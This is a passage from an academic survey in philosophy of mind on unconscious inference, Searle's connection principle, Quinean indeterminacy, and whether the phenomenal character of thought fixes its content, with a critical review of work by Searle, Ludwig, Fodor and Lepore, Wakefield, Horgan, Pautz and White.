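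The mushroom belief also differs from what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". An academic might sincerely say that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones but always vote against applicants with foreign degrees. It may be unsettled whether she believes the degrees are equally good, but it is clear what the belief would be.

### Whether unconscious inference is inference

Ludwig and Munroe's point about maps is part of a broader argument against explaining perception by unconscious inference. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed such explanations in 1867, and they are still popular. A simple example uses Emmert's law, according to which an object's perceived size is proportional to its perceived distance multiplied by the angle it takes up at the eye. With the angle in radians:

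- At a perceived distance of 5 metres, a bar that takes up 0.02 radians should look 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 metres long.
- At a perceived distance of 6 metres, the same bar should look 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 metres long.

If two equal bars lie across a drawing of a railway track, the upper one looks longer because the converging rails make it seem further away. On the theory in question, the visual system infers each bar's size from premises about its visual angle and distance.

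Ludwig and Munroe object that inferring is more than moving from one state to another. Someone who believes that it is raining and windy might come to believe that it is raining just because she associates rain with wind. To infer it, she has to take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Boghossian calls this the taking condition. The condition allows for bad inferences, because people can be wrong about whether their premises support their conclusion.

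A woman who looks at the drawing doesn't treat an angle and a distance as reasons for a conclusion about size. If anything does, it must be some smaller agent in her visual system. But the visual system has no preferences that its beliefs could help satisfy. It also lacks the concepts of angle, distance and multiplication, because to have them it would need to use them in other kinds of reasoning, and it doesn't. Ludwig and Munroe conclude that theorists have attributed their own reasoning to the mechanism they study.

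They also argue that a smaller agent would not help. If it needs still smaller agents to do its reasoning, the explanation never ends. If mechanisms that don't reason can explain what it does, they could have explained vision in the first place. The second half of this argument seems too strong. Mechanisms that don't reason presumably also explain how people reason, but it doesn't follow that people never reason. Ludwig and Munroe can reply that we know people make inferences, whereas the only evidence for inferences in the visual system is that they would explain what we see.

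A psychologist might say that she never meant "inference" and "representation" in their ordinary senses. Ludwig and Munroe think this is her only good option, but that it leaves very little of the ordinary idea of representation. They suggest calling a process "ratiomorphic" if its causes and effects are organised like reasoning, in a way that shows how it produces useful results. We can label one state "distance" and another "angle" and predict that misleading signs of depth will distort apparent size. But the states don't have to be about distance or angle, any more than a physical quantity has to be about the number we use to measure it. Only the resulting visual experience represents anything. If this is all that psychologists mean, the success of their theories is no evidence of thoughts in early vision.

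Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue in *Inferential Transitions* that unconscious inference can be genuine inference. On their account, the core of inference is a "bare inferential transition", in which a rule built into a system's architecture takes it from some sentence-like representations to others. For example, a system might always move from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", whatever P and Q are. It doesn't need a further belief that the premises support the conclusion. If it did, it would seem to need another belief linking that one to the conclusion, and so on endlessly, as Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that moving in accordance with a built-in rule is enough for implicitly taking the premises to support the conclusion, and that this can happen outside consciousness, even within the visual system.

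This is a good answer to the charge that unconscious inference needs a little reasoner inside the head. But it applies only to states with a sentence-like structure, not to a map or the firing of a single cell. It also works only if there is a fact about which rule the architecture contains. Kripke's sceptic would ask why the rule is "if P then Q, and P, so Q" rather than one that differs in cases the system will never encounter.

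Nicholas Shea defends a position between these two in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* (2024). He agrees that a chain of causes is not enough for the clearest cases of inference, but thinks a feeling that the conclusion follows can take the place of the belief that others require. This fits people better than early vision, since it is hard to see what in the visual system could have such a feeling about angles.

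Another reply is that inference need not meet the standards of a careful thinker. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) judges an inference by how well it exploits regularities in the surroundings. By this standard, relying on converging lines as a sign of distance is rational in most places, even though it misleads us about the drawing. This gives us a clear sense in which a visual process can be rational, which Smithies thinks is impossible. But he accepts that such processes can work well or badly, and even one that works well can't consider its conclusion and reject it. After the woman has measured the bars and no longer believes they are unequal, they still look unequal to her.

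Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe "rich" inferential transitions, which the subject is disposed to endorse. These are closer to judgement. If a woman suddenly realises where she left her keys, she may have worked it out without noticing, and she might accept the steps if someone laid them out. Experiments can test how often people do this. Smithies would also count it as reasoning if she could become conscious of what the steps were about. His disagreement with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum is therefore mainly about states she could never bring to mind.

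## Searle's argument that unconscious content depends on possible consciousness

Searle holds that a state has content only if it is conscious or can cause a conscious state with that content. He calls this the connection principle. It implies that a zombie's states have no content. Smithies allows that they could, though he makes access to consciousness a condition of reasoning. Searle argued for the principle in his 1990 article on cognitive science and developed the argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

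### Wanting water and wanting H2O

A person can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, even though water is H2O, because she may never have heard of H2O or may think it is a kind of bleach. Searle says that she wants the water under one aspect but not another, and he calls the way a state presents its object the state's aspectual shape. Perception has aspectual shape too, since someone who sees a car sees it from a certain side and as having a certain colour.

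Frege's example of the Morning Star and the Evening Star makes the same point about belief. Searle adds that the aspect has to matter to the person who has the state. A chemist can correctly describe the liquid in the woman's glass as H2O, but the woman doesn't think of it that way.

### The argument

Searle's argument has six steps in the article and seven in the book, but it rests on three premises:

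1. Every intentional state, conscious or not, has an aspectual shape.
2. Facts about behaviour and facts about neurons do not fix an aspectual shape.
3. While a state is unconscious, it consists only of facts about neurons.
4. So an unconscious state is intentional only as something able to cause a conscious state with the right aspectual shape.

The first premise distinguishes states that really have content from things we only describe as if they did. We could say that water flowing downhill looks for the easiest route and calculates the slope, but the water represents nothing. Searle argues that if it did, everything would be mental. But we mean it literally when we say that a man in a dreamless sleep believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado.

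In support of the second premise, Searle points out that whatever the thirsty woman does to get water is also a way of getting H2O. We could ask her which she wants, but her answer helps only if she means by "water" and "H2O" what we mean by them. Looking inside her head would not be enough either. Searle imagines a "brain-o-scope" that lets scientists see that she wants water and not H2O, but to read it, they would need a law connecting certain patterns of neural firing with the desire for water. A description of the firing would not itself describe how she thinks of what she wants.

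The behavioural half of this premise is harder to defend than the example suggests. Nobody can think of something as H2O without being ready to draw some conclusions about hydrogen, so an inferential-role theorist can say that the two desires differ in the reasoning they lead to. Searle has to reply, as Quine did about rabbits, that we could reinterpret the reasoning as well, so the premise depends heavily on Quine's argument.

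The third premise seems to produce a contradiction. The sleeper's belief about Denver has an aspectual shape, yet his head contains only neurons, which can't give it one. Searle answers that the belief is a feature of the man's brain that can cause him to think consciously that Denver is the capital. Similarly, a liquid on the shelf is poison because of what it would do to someone who drank it. Repression or brain damage might prevent the conscious thought from ever occurring, but the belief would still be the right kind of thing to cause it.

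### Rules of grammar and early vision

People need myelin, the fatty coating on nerve fibres, in order to think, but myelin is not itself a thought or a belief. On Searle's view, whatever in the brain produces grammatical speech is like myelin, and unlike the belief about Denver, if it could never cause a conscious thought of the rule it is supposed to represent. He takes the same view of the steps of early vision.

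In the 1990 article, Searle proposes a different way to explain what these processes do. Before Darwin, people might have said that a plant turns its leaves to the light because it is trying to survive. Biologists now say that a mechanism turns the leaves, and that plants with this mechanism survived. Searle wants psychologists to make the same change. When converging rails make a bar look longer, they should say that a neural mechanism produces this effect and that responding to signs of depth in this way is usually useful, rather than that the visual system infers the bar's length from its distance. Likewise, on his account, a neural mechanism makes a speaker's sentences follow a pattern that helps her to communicate, but nothing in her brain represents the pattern as a rule.

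Martin Davies objected in 1995 that there may be more than one kind of intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that Searle might be right about one kind, while cognitive science also uses others that don't depend on consciousness. Searle's distinction between real and as-if content excludes this possibility. But a damaged edge-detecting cell can fail to do what evolution selected it to do, whereas a stream can't make a mistake in flowing downhill. The cell seems to fall between the woman's desire for water and the stream's "search", even if its content is unsettled. Searle could reply that functions exist only relative to observers, since he thinks an object is a bathtub only because people use it as one. This is right about bathtubs, but eyes helped animals survive long before anyone could observe what eyes were for.

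### Searle's reply to Quine

As Searle describes it in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), Quine's argument about rabbits starts only from patterns of stimulation at a speaker's nerve endings and the sounds she is disposed to make in response. Quine assumes no thoughts or inner meanings between the two. Searle agrees that these facts leave it open whether she means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". But he argues that she knows from her own case that the two meanings differ, and which one she means. He concludes that Quine's theory leaves out a fact, and that the indeterminacy refutes the theory that leads to it.

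This supports the second premise of the argument about unconscious states. If there is a fact about what the speaker means, but her behaviour is compatible with her meaning something else, her behaviour does not fix what she means. Searle uses the same reasoning to answer Ned Block, who asked why there couldn't be a zombie with intentional states. Suppose engineers build a zombie that looks for water and announces that it doesn't want any H2O. We could interpret its words in several incompatible ways, and it has no experience that could make one interpretation correct. Searle concludes that its states have no aspectual shape and therefore no content, and he says that Quine's theory of meaning is the right one for zombies that talk.

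Quine would not have accepted that the speaker is better placed than her interpreters to know what she means. Hossein Khani, in *Quine and First-Person Authority*, explains that for Quine the indeterminacy "holds at home too", so there is no determinate meaning for her to know. A follower of Quine can add that when she says "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits", her sentence is true on either interpretation, provided we interpret "rabbit" and "rabbits" in the same way. Her confidence in it is therefore no evidence against Quine. Still, it is very hard to believe that thinking about a rabbit is no different from thinking about a part of one. Searle's starting point seems more secure than Quine's behaviourism.

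But the reply doesn't give Searle all he needs. It counts against a theory limited to stimuli and speech, but not obviously against one that includes the organisation of the speaker's brain, its history and its surroundings. It also doesn't show that consciousness supplies what the behavioural facts lack. In *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore complain that Searle doesn't explain why potential consciousness, rather than "relative humidity or time of day", should distinguish real content from as-if content.

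### Whether the facts about neurons are enough

Searle rejects dualism and thinks that brain processes cause everything in the mind, including the aspectual shapes of conscious thoughts. Ludwig (1993) argues in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle* that this view undermines Searle's argument. Searle has to say that the facts about a sleeper's neurons are not sufficient to give the sleeper's belief an aspectual shape, but "sufficient" can mean two things.

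If Searle means that a description of the neurons doesn't logically imply anything about aspects, he may be right. But the neurons could still give the belief its aspectual shape by natural law, and then we would have no reason to bring in consciousness. He may instead mean that the neurons don't do this even by natural law. Ludwig then asks whether that is true of all neural facts or only of those behind unconscious states. If it is true of all of them, the brain could not produce conscious thoughts either, which contradicts Searle's view. If it is true only of those behind unconscious states, Searle has assumed what he set out to prove.

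Searle had told earlier critics that specifying the neural features of a state is not yet specifying its aspectual shape. Ludwig answers that this is equally true of conscious states, so it can't show that unconscious ones are worse off. Searle had also called his argument "explanatory though not demonstrative". It may be best to read it that way, as a claim that the connection principle makes sense of unconscious beliefs and that nothing else does. (Ludwig himself accepts the principle. He thinks a better argument for it would start by asking what makes an unconscious state one person's and not another's.)

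Searle could perhaps escape the dilemma by saying that the brain gives a thought its aspectual shape by making it conscious, so an unconscious state would have no way to get one. But this assumes that aspectual shape exists only in consciousness, and Robert Van Gulick objected in 1995 that Searle had built consciousness into the notion from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Van Gulick thinks Searle's argument fails if we understand aspectual shape in a less contentious way.

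This objection seems right. Searle says that an aspect must matter to the agent and exist from the agent's point of view. If that means the agent has to experience it, few of his opponents will agree that every intentional state has an aspectual shape. If it means only that a state represents a thing in one way and not another, consciousness seems unnecessary. Suppose a shop's database has two records for one customer, one under her maiden name and one under her married name. When she moves house, a clerk corrects only one address, so the computer treats her differently depending on which record it uses. Searle would say the records are about her only because people use them to keep track of customers. But a brain might keep two such records of one person for its own use, and he hasn't shown that the difference between them would need consciousness.

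In *The ontology of aspectual shape*, Kurthen and Linke (1995) find a related confusion in Searle's use of "ontology". It can refer to which facts there are, to the properties that make a state the state it is, or to how something is present in experience. The claim that there are only neural facts about a sleeping man is about which facts there are, and it doesn't imply that none of those facts makes his belief a belief about Denver.

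### What "potentially conscious" means

According to the connection principle, unconscious intentional states could in some sense be conscious. Fodor and Lepore looked for a sense that would make the principle plausible and put it in conflict with cognitive science, but they could not find one.

Searle's claim that unconscious states with content must be possibly conscious might mean only that we can imagine the state being conscious. But linguists don't deny that we can imagine this about rules of grammar. If a pill made people aware of the rules they use, linguists could ask English speakers what the rules are, and their theories would survive. Searle's claim might instead mean that some state with the same content could be conscious. This is also true of rules of grammar, because linguists consciously think about them.

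Fodor and Lepore conclude that the principle conflicts with linguistics only if it means that the very same state could have been conscious. They doubt that this is always so, and give the example of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People who have this experience can guess the word's first letter and number of syllables much better than chance. A standard explanation is that each word a person knows has a representation with a level of excitation between 0 and 1, and the word comes to mind when the level passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, a representation at 0.6 influences the person's guesses, but at 0.8 she says the word and stops searching. The kind of mental state a person is in depends partly on what the state does, so the state at 0.6 may be of a different kind from the state at 0.8. If so, the state at 0.6 could not have been conscious, much as a particular shout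 perhaps could not have been a whisper.

Fodor and Lepore admit that this is a technical objection, and Searle has a reasonable answer to it. The conclusion of his argument is that an unconscious state can cause a conscious one, and a cause need not be the same state as its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sometimes writes as if the unconscious state itself could become conscious, but the causal version fits his argument better.

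The causal version has its own difficulty. A linguist's brain uses a rule of English whenever she listens to someone speak it. After years of noticing which sentences sound wrong, she works out the rule. Whatever in her brain embodies the rule has then helped cause a conscious thought with the same content. Searle would need to explain why this causal route doesn't count but the one from the sleeper's belief to his thought about Denver does.

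Searle also has to say which states could be conscious "in principle." He imagines people who can never become aware of wanting water, although their brains have the configuration that goes with that desire in everyone else. He says that they do want water, because the configuration is able to cause a conscious desire and something in them blocks it. Critics reply that the same reasoning applies to unconscious rules of grammar. They describe people who are aware of the rules they use, and whose brain state when they use a particular rule is the same as ours. By Searle's reasoning, our own use of the rule is potentially conscious, and something in us blocks it. Unless he can rule out such people, his principle doesn't rule out unconscious rules.

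### Whether a capacity has the content of what it causes

When the sleeper wakes up and someone asks him about Colorado, he thinks that Denver is its capital, and this thought has an aspectual shape. Pitt asks whether the sleeper's belief had the same shape before he woke. If it did, Searle has equated having an aspectual shape with being able to cause one, which Pitt finds incoherent.

The sleeping man's belief might instead have had a different, unconscious kind of aspectual shape. If this was enough to give the belief content, a state can have content whatever its relation to consciousness, and Searle has not established the connection he wanted. If it was not enough, the belief had no content, and there are no unconscious intentional states.

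Searle's comparison with poison suggests how he might reply. He rejects the picture of unconscious beliefs as fish that look the same below the surface as above it, and says that a submerged belief "can't keep its conscious shape". So he could accept that no aspectual shape is present while the man sleeps. On this account, the statement that the man believes that Denver is the capital describes what his brain can cause, and it is literally true in the same way as the statement that an unopened bottle contains poison. This is a sensible account of standing beliefs, but it gives such a belief an aspectual shape only in the sense that the belief can produce a state that has one. Pitt seems right that this is not the same as having content.

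The problem is greater for unconscious thoughts, because a thought has to occur at a particular time. Suppose a woman goes to bed not knowing where her keys are and wakes up realising that they are in the car. If her brain states during the night had content only as capacities to cause conscious thoughts, then no thought about the car occurred until she woke, although something happened in her brain that led to one. Searle accepts much the same about a man who crawls around on the floor because a hypnotist told him to, but explains that he may have dropped his watch. In Searle's view, the man unconsciously intends to obey the order, but apart from what he is conscious of, the only facts at that moment are about his brain and what it can cause. So even if the connection principle is true, it allows for unconscious beliefs and intentions without giving us any unconscious thoughts.

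### Wakefield on Freud

Freud thought that unconscious ideas are mental states and not just states of the brain. Searle compares such ideas with furniture in a dark attic, which keeps all its usual features even though nobody can see it. He objects that nothing in the brain could be an unconscious idea of this kind.

Jerome Wakefield (2018) makes this objection more precise in *"Unconscious" as "Mental and Not Conscious"*. He argues that Freud's case for unconscious mental states does not depend on his theory of repression, although commentators usually suppose that it does. Freud could not use repression to show that unconscious ideas exist, because pushing an idea out of consciousness might destroy it or leave behind only a physical disposition to have it again. He needed a more general argument that a mental state can be unconscious at all.

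Wakefield's *Do Unconscious Mental States Exist?* (2001) reconstructs Freud's argument and rejects it. According to Wakefield, Freud held that all mental states are essentially representations in the brain and that consciousness is incidental. On this view, since conscious states have determinate content, unconscious states must have it too. But Wakefield agrees with Searle that, because of Quine's indeterminacy, neither behaviour nor neurons can fix a determinate content. He extends the point to other theories that leave out the first person, and to theories that fix unconscious content by its causal relations to conscious states.

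Searle's example of a rebellious schoolboy shows why this matters to psychoanalysis. An analyst says that the boy defies his teachers because he unconsciously hates his father, and the school stands for the father. But hatred of whoever punishes him, or of men in authority, might explain his behaviour equally well. If nothing about his brain determines which of these he hates, the analyst's explanation is no more correct than the others.

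Wakefield claims only that no available theory gives Freud what he needs. This conclusion is more modest than Searle's, so Ludwig's dilemma doesn't affect it. Wakefield also thinks that to have real content, a brain state must not only be able to cause a conscious thought but also have the natural function of representing what that thought represents.

A defender of Freud could reply, in line with Bergman's account of belief, that further facts about the causes and effects of the boy's hatred might show that he hates his father and not men in authority. Those facts would not show that he hates his father and not his father's undetached parts, but analysts don't need to make that distinction. The reply may well save analysts' explanations, but if the boy's conscious thoughts are about his father and not the parts, it doesn't save Freud's claim that unconscious ideas are essentially the same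 as conscious ones.

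## The argument that experience makes thought determinate

Searle thinks that a conscious thought can be about a rabbit and not about its undetached parts, but he doesn't explain how consciousness makes the difference. George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave an answer in 2007, which Horgan and Graham developed in 2012. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some thoughts have determinate content.
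2. No causal, functional or other physical facts that leave out experience fix this content.
3. The phenomenal character of the thoughts does fix it.
4. So determinate thought depends on experience.

The third premise means that what it is like to have a thought is enough to give it one content and not another. If a person is thinking that there is a rabbit, anyone with exactly the same experience is also thinking that there is a rabbit. The argument applies only to content that two people with identical experiences share. If two women on different continents have identical experiences while each thinks about the river in front of her, which river each one means depends on her surroundings.

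### Whether thoughts are obviously determinate

Quine and Dennett reject the first premise because they deny that there is any fact about content beyond what the best interpretation of a person's behaviour settles. Horgan and Graham answer that determinacy is obvious. Horgan and Tienson (2002) had already invited readers to check for themselves. They say that what it is like to think that rabbits have tails differs from what it is like to think that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets".

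In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, Pautz doubts that introspection can settle such a theoretical question. He imagines people who are physically like us and have all our sensory experiences, including the words that run through our heads, but who lack any further experience of thinking. Horgan and Graham's counterparts among these people would also say that their thoughts are obviously determinate. Horgan and Graham's own theory implies that these counterparts would be wrong, so finding it obvious that our thoughts are determinate is not a reliable guide to whether they are.

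Horgan and Graham could reply that they have evidence their counterparts lack, just as someone in pain has evidence lacked by someone who only behaves as if he is in pain. This would be a good reply if the experience of thinking were as unmistakable as pain, but many people say they can't find any such experience.

A person can also notice that two thoughts differ without knowing what each is about. Suppose the thought about rabbits and the thought about rabbit parts do feel different. This suggests they are different thoughts, but Quine could accept that and still say that nothing settles which of them is about rabbits.

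Even so, the first premise is much easier to believe than its denial, at least for simple thoughts. Pautz mentions an intermediate position, that beliefs closely tied to perception are determinate but beliefs about electrons or arithmetic are not. The first premise would still be true, since it is only about some thoughts, but the argument would then not help explain what makes people mean plus.

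### How much the second premise claims

The trouble existing theories have with rabbits and addition is some evidence for the second premise. But the premise rules out every physical theory of content that leaves out experience, including those nobody has thought of yet. Pautz complains that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither give a general reason why all such theories must fail nor refute the existing ones individually. He agrees with William Lycan that the record so far is a "dismal failure", but a contributor to the discussion Gualtiero started thought this record was not a very strong argument by itself, "although it is something and not nothing". That seems about right, since for centuries nobody could explain how children inherit their parents' features, and this didn't show that heredity was not physical.

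A more general reason is supposed to come from the story of the Martian who knows every physical fact about the Earth but can't tell whether people are thinking about rabbits. But the story shows at most that nobody could work out the content of a thought from a physical description. Someone who didn't know that heat is the motion of molecules could know how fast every molecule in a kettle was moving without realising that the kettle was hot, even though the motion would make it hot.

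A better reason is that the difficulty about undetached rabbit parts would defeat any theory that relied only on physical relations between brain states and rabbits. But it would not defeat Ryder's appeal to the best causal explanations or Lewis's appeal to naturalness, so defenders of the second premise would have to show that these appeals also fail.

### Whether thinking has a feel of its own

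"Cognitive phenomenology" is the phenomenal character, or feel, that thinking is supposed to have in addition to the sounds, images, bodily sensations and emotions that may accompany it. Pitt holds that conscious thought has a distinctive kind of feel, that different thoughts feel different, and that thoughts with the same feel have the same content. The argument about determinacy depends on the feel fixing the content, but most of the evidence bears only on whether thoughts have a feel and whether that feel differs between thoughts.

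Horgan and Tienson take one piece of evidence from Galen Strawson. When two people listen to the same speech and only one knows the language, they hear the same sounds but have very different experiences. A single listener can notice a similar change with the sentence "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which sounds like nonsense until she realises that "to dog" means to follow, and that the sentence says that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. Experience can also differ between two readings of an ambiguous sentence. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be a complaint about guests or about having to go and see people, and it sounds the same either way, but the experience of hearing it is different.

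The senses and emotions could explain all of this. A person who knows a language hears gaps between words where someone who doesn't know it hears a continuous stream. Someone who takes the relatives to be guests may picture them on her sofa, and solving the puzzle about the dogs may bring a small feeling of relief. Horgan and Tienson reply that people often think without words. A man talking philosophy in his workshop might reach for a tool that is out of sight, aware that it is in a certain cabinet, without saying anything about it to himself. They add that even when we think in words, we experience the words as meaningful, not as mere sounds.

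The example of the man in the workshop shows that not all thinking is inner speech, but he might still have a faint image of the cabinet, or a sense of where to move his hand. The point about words describes the experience well, but someone who thinks experience is entirely sensory will say that the words seem meaningful because of the images and expectations they call up. So it is plausible, though not established, that understanding has a feel of its own.

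In 2004, Pitt published an argument that rests on self-knowledge rather than on comparing examples. A woman thinking about her rent can tell straight away, without watching her own behaviour, that she is thinking and not in pain, and that she is not thinking about her sister. She also knows what her thought is. Pitt argues that she could not know these things if thoughts had no feel, or if her thought about the rent felt the same as a thought about her sister. On his view, she recognises a thought much as she recognises the taste of a lemon.

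Pautz objects that someone might be directly aware of a thought that has no feel. Bertrand Russell, for example, believed that we can be directly acquainted with the fact that two plus two equals four, which is not an experience. Pautz also returns to the people who lack any special experience of thinking. One of them sees a tomato, hears the words "that's a round tomato" in her head and understands them as we do. When asked what she believes, she answers correctly without working it out. It would be strange to deny that she knows what she believes.

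Pitt could say that her answer is only a reliable hunch, because nothing in her experience presents the belief to her. But it isn't an ordinary hunch, since it fits the words she hears in her head and everything she sees herself do. Pitt's argument is strongest for thoughts that come without words or images, where it is harder to say how we know what we are thinking. Even there, it supports the claim that we can recognise our thoughts by their feel, but something else might have given them their content.

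### Whether the feel is reliable and rich enough

Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, describes trying the experiment on himself. He thought that George Bush was President of the United States, and the thought came with the sights and sounds of a televised speech. After wandering around the room, he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive. He admits he may have been mistaken about his experience, or even about what he was thinking. But he says students who try this report wildly different results, and he suspects that what people find depends on the theory they start with.

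A defender of cognitive phenomenology can reply that the speech was sensory and so was never the feel of the thought itself. Whatever the two occasions had in common might be easy to miss because it is so familiar. Wilson's report therefore weakens the case for the third premise without refuting it. If a trained philosopher can look for the feel of a thought and not find it, other philosophers can't show by introspection alone that the feel is there, much less that it is rich enough to distinguish rabbits from their parts.

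Horgan and Tienson try to show that any two beings with the same experiences throughout their lives would share much of the content of their thoughts. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that this position also seems to need the claim that the same content always comes with the same feel. Without that claim, beings with different experiences, or none, might have thoughts with the same content. For instance, Paul Bach-y-Rita gave blind people a kind of vision by connecting a camera to a device that pressed patterns on their backs. If what they perceived could have the same content as sight, the feel of seeing would not be what gives sight its content. But if feel and content always vary together, it is unclear why we should say that the feel fixes the content rather than the reverse.

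The argument from determinacy offers a partial answer, because its second premise is that nothing physical could make thought determinate without experience. If that premise is true, a being with no experiences could not have the same determinate thoughts as we do. Another answer is that having the feel and having the content are the same thing, so neither comes first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitt and Mendelovici both favour a view of this kind. On such a view, though, the feel doesn't explain the content in terms of anything simpler.

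Bailey and Richards also doubt that there are enough feels. People can think indefinitely many thoughts, because they can always combine the same concepts in new ways. If each feel were simple, a finite mind would need an unlimited supply of them. So the feels of thoughts would have to be built from parts, as sentences are, and mental images don't seem to work like this. Compare two thoughts:

- There are subsets, and there are rabbit tails, and there are undetached rabbit parts.
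- Undetached rabbit parts have tail subsets.

The same images could accompany the thought that the nurse thanked the doctor and the thought that the doctor thanked the nurse, yet one thought could be true and the other false. This seems decisive against the idea that images fix content. It is less effective against the idea that a special feel of thinking does, since the two thoughts might well feel different. Bailey and Richards answer that we suppose the feel has this structure only because we already know that the content has it, which is a reason to think that the content comes first.

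Some philosophers who believe that experience is the source of content also think that the feel of thought is too thin to fix what a thought is about. Mendelovici holds that thoughts have a feel, but that it falls well short of what we ordinarily suppose they are about. Someone thinking about inflation, for example, may experience little more than a vague sense of prices going up. Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, takes the content of a thought to be the way the thinker conceives of things, for instance by sight, by memory or by description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he in effect holds that only perception and other sensory states get their content directly from experience. He also thinks that experience makes a thought seem to be directed at something, but that relations to the outside world are needed to settle what it refers to.

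Pautz also traces determinacy to sensory experience. He thinks that seeing something round has a content that physical facts don't fix, and that a person's actual and possible sensory experiences, together with the way her mental states work, fix what she thinks. If he is right, the first two premises can be true even if thinking has no special feel. To rule this out, Graham, Horgan and Tienson would have to show that the people in Pautz's example, who have all our sensory experiences, have much less determinate thoughts than we do. Pautz's account seems promising for thoughts about rabbits and tomatoes, but it is less clear that it could work for addition, because a person's experiences of counting are as limited as the sums she has done.

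### Why a feel should pick out plus

Kripke considered the idea that meaning plus by "+" is an experience with a feel of its own. He asked how it would help if someone always had a particular kind of headache when she thought of the plus sign. She couldn't work out from the headache whether to answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 + 57. The same seems true of any feel that merely accompanies a thought.

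Defenders of the argument reply that the experience of thinking is more like visual experience than like a headache. A visual experience of a round thing presents it as round without anyone having to interpret the experience, and they say that the experience of thinking that two plus two is four presents addition in the same way. Strawson considered how experience can make content so definite and answered, "It just can".

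White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, finds this kind of answer unsatisfactory because it repeats what needed explaining. The comparison with vision also helps less than it seems to. An experience can plausibly present a round shape, because the whole shape can be in view at once, but addition has infinitely many cases, and nobody experiences more than a few of them. The feel of a thought about addition would have to determine all the other cases without presenting them.

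Pautz describes three cases that make the difficulty more vivid. In one, a change in a baby's brain briefly gives it the feel that adults have when they think that two plus two is four. Nothing else about the baby changes, so it still can't count. Pautz thinks the baby plainly isn't thinking about addition. In another case, Charlie has the feel of thinking that there is a picture on the wall behind him. But the words in his head are about a clock, he is ready to imagine a clock, and he would turn round if someone asked him the time. Despite that feeling, he seems to believe there is a clock behind him.

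In the last case, the feel of thinking about rabbits and the feel of thinking about undetached rabbit parts change places in a man called Elmer, while his behaviour and all his sensory experiences stay the same. If the feel fixes the content, Elmer now thinks about undetached rabbit parts whenever he looks at a whole rabbit and says "There's a rabbit". Pautz finds this absurd. If he is right, a difference in feel can't settle which thought is about rabbits.

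Charles Siewert, who also believes that thought has a feel, rejects cases like the baby's as impossible. He thinks that a person can have the feel of a particular thought only as part of a much larger set of experiences and abilities. Pautz answers that if the feel of thinking is separate from sensory experience, it should be possible to have one without the other, just as someone can hear a sound without seeing any particular colour. He allows that some separate things might be necessarily connected, as some philosophers think an electron's charge and behaviour are. But Siewert's view would require a great many necessary connections between feels and abilities, with nothing to explain them.

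Siewert's reply is reasonable, since it is hard to imagine what it would be like for a baby to have the experience of understanding a sum. But it gives abilities a large part in determining content. If the baby can't think about addition until it can count, the ability to count, rather than the experience, may be what determines the content. The abilities people actually have don't rule out every function like quus, so a defender can still say that the feel settles what they leave open, though how it does so remains unexplained. Papic tests phenomenal, causal and teleological theories against Kripke's challenge in a doctoral thesis, *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* (2024/25), and concludes that none of them meets it.

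### Attention and grouping in perception

White tries to explain how experience makes content determinate, starting with perception. He thinks that other thoughts get at least part of their determinacy from their relations to what people perceive, rather than from a special feel of thinking. Indeterminacy also arises for the simplest things we see. Someone looking at a circle might be seeing it as a circle, as a brief stage in a circle's history or as a set of arcs.

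White first suggests that attention helps to settle this. In an experiment by Marisa Carrasco and colleagues, people looked at a point midway between two striped patches. Just before the patches appeared, a brief cue drew their attention to the left, the right or the centre. They then reported which way the stripes ran in the patch with the higher contrast. They tended to choose the patch they were attending to, and to treat its contrast as higher than it was. Carrasco and colleagues concluded that attention changes how things look.

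Jacob Beck and Keith Schneider disagree, pointing out that attention makes no difference to people's answers when they only have to say whether the two patches have the same contrast. So in the original experiment, people may have picked the patch that stood out more when they had to choose quickly. White argues that attention could affect content on either interpretation. If it changes how much contrast a patch seems to have, it changes how the experience represents the patch. Even if it only makes the patch stand out, it can still determine which thing the experience is about. Attention also helps bind colours, shapes and movements into the perception of a single object. White therefore suggests that attending to the same animal in different ways could make us see it as a rabbit or as a collection of parts.

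White uses the principles of grouping that the Gestalt psychologists discovered to explain what attention selects. People tend to see things as belonging together if they are close or similar to each other, lie inside a closed outline, or move together. A rabbit has a continuous outline, so we see it as one thing rather than an assembly of parts. Its front and back also move together, so we see a single animal that lasts through time rather than a series of rabbit stages. William Prinzmetal reported evidence that grouping marks out objects in this way. People sometimes mistakenly combine the features of different things, such as when they see a colour in the wrong place, and they do this less often when the features belong to different groups.

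This is much more informative than saying only that experience can make content determinate. But grouping probably doesn't separate the original candidates. The undetached parts of a rabbit lie inside the same outline as the rabbit and move when it moves. Grouping explains why we see one connected thing rather than a scattered collection, but the undetached parts in Quine's alternative are connected too.

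White's account also faces the objection that experience plays no part in making content determinate. Attention and grouping are processes in the visual system, and they might fix what a perception represents whether or not they also change what it is like to have that perception. A robot with a camera could group patches of light by their outline and movement. If grouping makes the content determinate, this looks like the kind of physical explanation that the second premise rules out.

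White offers two replies. The first is that we would have little reason to think grouping affects perception if it did not affect experience. In the Kanizsa figure, for example, three black discs with wedges missing make us see a white triangle that isn't there, and the triangle looks brighter than the equally white page around it. We say people perceive a triangle mainly because that is how the figure looks to them. This is a good account of how we find out what a perception represents, but something else could make it represent a triangle. White's second reply is that processes in the visual system have no determinate content of their own, because the causal and biological theories that might explain such content all fail. That may be true, but it relies on the second premise and so can't be used to support it.

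### The consequence for physicalism

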